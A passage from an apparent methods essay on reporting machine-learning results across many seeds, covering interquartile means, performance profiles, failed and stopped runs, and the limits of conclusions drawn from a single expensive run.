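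For a single task, the interquartile mean has a serious weakness because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. If only two of the ten robots had failed, it would have been about 8 m, with no sign of the failures. On Sahu and Pandey's filter task, the interquartile mean was 0.56, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.81. The wide interval correctly indicates a problem, but 0.56 still falls between the two groups of scores, and few runs came near it.

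Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a *performance profile*, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score instead of reducing the runs to one summary. For the ten robots, the line would stay flat at 70% from 0.8 m to 7.6 m, showing the gap between the three low scores and the seven high ones.

The share above a threshold is easier to read, but the experimenter has to fix the threshold before seeing the results. In this example, any threshold between 0.8 and 7.6 m gives seven successes. When results are less clearly separated, someone could set the threshold just below a favoured method's weakest run. Reporting the average of the successful runs as well, here 8.0 m, helps readers distinguish a method that succeeds more often from one that produces better walkers.

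*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses both the most common result across seeds and the average to study abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. The most common result jumps at a certain model size, while the average rises more gradually because the proportion of successful runs is growing. An experimenter who ran one seed at each size would probably see only the jump.

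Averaging can also create a gradual rise that no run contains. In Zhang's longer evolutionary runs on the staircase task, reward stayed on a plateau and then rose by more than 2 points in a single generation. One pair of runs started with a good design. Of the other eight runs, six made this jump, at generations 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 and 12, and two never did. An average of these eight would climb in small steps from generation 5 onwards and suggest steady improvement. Plotting each run as its own thin line would show the sudden jumps and the two runs without one.

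Ten points or curves fit easily into one figure, so the figure should show every run and the text should give the share that succeeded. When there are too many tasks for that, the paper can show profiles and publish the individual scores as a data file.

### Failed and stopped runs

Suppose an experimenter starts 12 runs, stops four halfway through because they look hopeless, and gets seven good robots from the other eight. The success rate is 7 in 12, or 58%. Leaving out the stopped runs would raise it to 88%.

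Zhang's comparison of two search methods shows how much it can matter whether failed runs are counted as losses or as missing data. In two of the five pairs, the two-objective search produced no body with enough reward, so there was no wave score to compare. Zhang counted both as losses, which gave three wins in five. Treating them as missing data would have given three wins in three. A correction for group size then removed one of the wins.

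Stopping a poor run early saves money but may end it just before it succeeds. Half of the jumps in Zhang's staircase runs came in the last two of the 12 generations. If Zhang had stopped one generation earlier, the two search methods would have tied, each succeeding in two of the four pairs that started without a good design. The experimenter therefore needs to fix the run length, and any rule for ending a run early, before comparing methods.

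A crash counts as a failure if the method could have caused it, for example by making the physics unstable or the network's weights infinite. The experimenter can replace a run lost to a power cut, since the method didn't cause it, but should still report the lost run. Simulated bodies became unstable in 142 of Zhang's 34,272 tests with simple controllers, and Zhang kept their scores up to that point.

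There can be good reasons to leave failed runs out of a later analysis. *Through the Looking Glass* studies how readable a language model's internal workings are, and a broken model can look misleadingly readable. It separated the three failed models from the five good ones by how well they predicted text, using a rule fixed before anyone calculated readability, and it lists all eight. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, also states that it dropped no seeds. It ran each method three to six times and warns that spreads estimated from three runs are preliminary.

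### One expensive run

Researchers often object, with some reason, that this many runs would take too much compute. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games, under the standard rules, take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. The largest language models take far more compute to train, and nobody will train one 16 times to confirm a gain of 5 points.

One run can show that a method is able to produce a walking robot, but it is very weak evidence of how often the method would succeed. At the 95% level, a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as one in 20, and that limit assumes that no unreported failures came first.

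One training seed is also enough for some measurements of a finished model. Verma accepts a single seed for a text-generation system's speed if repeated timings agree, because the claim is about that system. Verma rejects a single seed for a 2-point gain in accuracy or for any claim that a method is stable, because those claims depend on the results of other training runs.

A study with more than one run but fewer than 99 can limit its claims to those its number of runs supports. Sahu and Pandey calculate that five seeds or fewer are enough to show that training beats an untrained agent that almost never takes the right action. They would need about 46 seeds per task to distinguish the filter task (0.53) from the form-field task (0.71), so they treat the two as equally difficult.

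Faster software can make it practical to do many more runs. *CRAX* runs its physics on a GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues used a single GPU to complete hundreds of training runs in two weeks. They estimate that the same work would have taken close to a year with the most widely used alternative. If faster software isn't an option, an experimenter can run a smaller version of the experiment many times and the full version once. The small runs may show that the method sometimes fails, but the failure rate could differ at full size, so the report should keep the two sets of results separate and state that the full-size result comes from one run.
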